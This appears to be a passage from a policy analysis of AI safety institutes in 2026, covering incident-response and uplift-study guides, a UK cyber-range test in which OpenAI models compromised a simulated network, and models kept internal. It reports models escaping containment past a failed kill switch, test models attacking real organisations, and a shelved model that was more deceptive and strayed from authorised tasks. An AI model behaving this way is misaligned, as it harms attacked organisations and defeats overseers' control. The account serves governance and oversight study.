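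### Guides to incidents and uplift

By late November, CAISSI had issued two guides under its new name. Both are about methods, and neither reports how a particular model performed.

One is called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The institute had been working on incidents since at least May, when Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from NIST and the institute. Raunak and Cihon wanted to add AI to governments' and companies' existing plans for cyberattacks, to limit the damage to "critical services or infrastructure" when AI systems fail while in use.

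The autumn guide covers an earlier stage, when a developer is still training or evaluating the model. The July break-ins, in which models being tested attacked real organisations, happened between the two. To prepare for that kind of accident, a company has to decide who can stop a run, how to cut the model off from the internet, what records to keep and whom to warn. These preparations matter even if nobody is trying to misuse the model.

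This takes the institute somewhat beyond the risks in its mandate. A model that escapes from a test environment is a security problem for the company it attacks, so officials can classify the subject as cybersecurity without mentioning alignment. But the cause is the model's own behaviour rather than a criminal's request. The guide is also voluntary, and it gives advice on handling an accident rather than a test of how likely one is.

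The other document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared on 24 November as a first draft for public comment. It covers uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help.

Suppose 20% of people with only a search engine complete a difficult laboratory task, and 35% of those with a model do. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but it can also be reported as making success 1.75 times as likely or multiplying the odds of success by about 2.2. All three are correct, but the last sounds the most alarming, so a common guide is useful even if it only gets researchers to report the same measure.

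Sample size is a bigger problem. By the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%. If the real rise is only to 25%, they need almost 1,100 in each. Recruiting that many people and supervising them in a laboratory takes months, but testers often get a new model only a few weeks before launch. Unless developers allow much more time, testers will usually finish a proper uplift study after the model is already on sale.

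Other choices can also change the answer. Novices may gain a lot from a model from which an expert learns nothing, and people who have used chatbots for years will get more out of one than people who haven't. The result also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on. Researchers usually have to substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one, then argue that skill at the harmless task is some evidence of skill at the dangerous one.

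The method is not specific to national security, and a hospital could use it to find out whether a model helps nurses. The institute will most likely use it to study the risks in its mandate, since governments most want to know how much a model would help someone with biological or chemical weapons. The method measures how much a model helps a person who wants its help, so it would not detect a model that deceives its user or pursues a goal nobody gave it.

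Some of the institute's earlier work was broader too. Before its name changed, it had agreed to support the evaluation of models that federal agencies buy through a service called USAi, according to NIST. It had also published guidance on the statistics of testing and a review of how organisations monitor AI after deployment. Much of this would be useful to anyone who tests AI, but it doesn't replace the missing reports on American models because it doesn't show how any model performed.

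### Britain's hardest cyber range

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test of two OpenAI models on the institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its American counterpart no longer publishes results of this kind.

Both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, far less than a company would pay a professional team for the same attempt.

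The range was harder than the one Claude Mythos Preview had beaten in April, which was small and weakly defended. The testers had set up Zero Energy securely and had not deliberately planted a way to break in. Both models had to do original security research to get through. In less than eight months, models went from three successes in ten attempts on the easier network to success in every completed run on this one.

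Several conditions helped the models. OpenAI had switched off their safeguards and, as in the April test, nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the testers' set-up also gave the models more access at the start than intended.

The mistake matters because getting a first foothold is often the hardest part of a real attack. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a well-secured network once they are partly inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

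A perfect record is also weaker evidence when it comes from fewer runs. Five successes in five attempts would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 48%, and ten in ten with one as low as 69%. But the exact rate would matter little to an attacker who could keep trying unnoticed at $168 an attempt. Even at 48%, four attempts would give a 93% chance of at least one success for under $700.

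The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk on the company's scale. The government test was a useful check on the company's description of its own product, though the company had already given the more alarming answer and the test confirmed it.

Publication came in December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The institute had been testing GPT-6 Astra around its launch, and some of the attacks on Zero Energy may have taken place before release, but the publication date doesn't show whether they did. Access to versions without safeguards shows that OpenAI was cooperating closely, but not that the results arrived in time to affect either launch.

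Zero Energy may already be of limited use for testing the next generation of models. If new models beat it every time, the institute will not be able to use it to tell which is stronger, as happened with Cybench. It could add defenders, remove the extra access or build a harder network, but each change would make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### Do government tests change releases?

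In the clearest case that autumn of a test stopping a release, the company ran the test itself. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

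OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests and credited neither government institute. The problem involved deception and unauthorised action, which are outside the three risks mentioned in CAISSI's duties, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have passed an American government test limited to those risks. The UK institute looks for such behaviour and could in principle have found the same problem.

Giving up a launch loses a company money, so OpenAI's decision to do so shows that internal testing can have consequences. In November, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But its executives had reportedly ignored warnings earlier in the year, and outsiders cannot know how many other models narrowly passed a test that OpenAI wrote, ran and marked itself.

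Government tests have had a smaller but well-documented effect on the products themselves. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made their products safer by fixing flaws that the institutes had found, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards. No company is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed a launch because of an institute's results.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem, because private warnings may have delayed some releases without anybody outside learning of it. If testers told a company about a serious flaw two weeks before launch, the company could move the date and give no reason. The institutes keep many results confidential, and a developer would rather take credit for its own caution than announce that a government had caught its mistake.

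The US government used other means to restrict models in 2026. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to limit a release. Officials may have drawn on government tests in either case, but neither institute publicly recommended the restrictions. The threat of such restrictions probably makes companies take a tester's private warning more seriously, even though the tester cannot impose them.

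### Models that never reach the public

All of this assumes that a company wants to release its model. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

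Keeping a model off the market protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but does little about a model that misbehaves while the company's own engineers are using it, often with access to valuable code and powerful computers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In September, TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training after an unreleased model escaped containment and its kill switch failed.

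A government test scheduled around a launch would miss such a model altogether. The existing arrangements could reach it only in limited ways.

| Arrangement | What brings a model into it | Could it reach a model kept inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | The developer supplies a model | Yes, if the developer offers it; the institute has tested unreleased models |
| June executive order | The developer asks for an assessment of a model under development | Yes, but only for hacking, and only if the developer asks |
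| September accord | Training or deployment | Yes, through the company's own controls and its chosen auditor |
| CAISSI's incident guide | An incident during training or evaluation | Yes, as advice |
| UK institute's tests | The developer gives access | Yes, if the developer agrees |

As written, the accord has the broadest reach because it applies during training. But it is the companies' own promise, and the government would not necessarily see an auditor's findings. Under the other arrangements, a company has some reason to volunteer a model it expects to release, because testers can help fix the model's safeguards before launch. That reason mostly disappears if the company does not plan to release the model.

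Internal models also make the published results harder to interpret. The UK institute estimates that open models' hacking abilities are four to seven months behind those of the closed models it has tested. If companies keep their strongest closed models internal, the true gap is larger, and a government relying on published scores will underestimate what American developers already have.

A better trigger for testing would be the day a company first lets its own staff use a new model for real work. The most alarming incidents with Mythos Preview involved early versions that Anthropic's staff were already using. Testing at that point would give an institute less time to prepare, and the model would still be changing. Companies would also have to tell the government that the model existed, and they would be asked to reveal their most valuable secrets much earlier.
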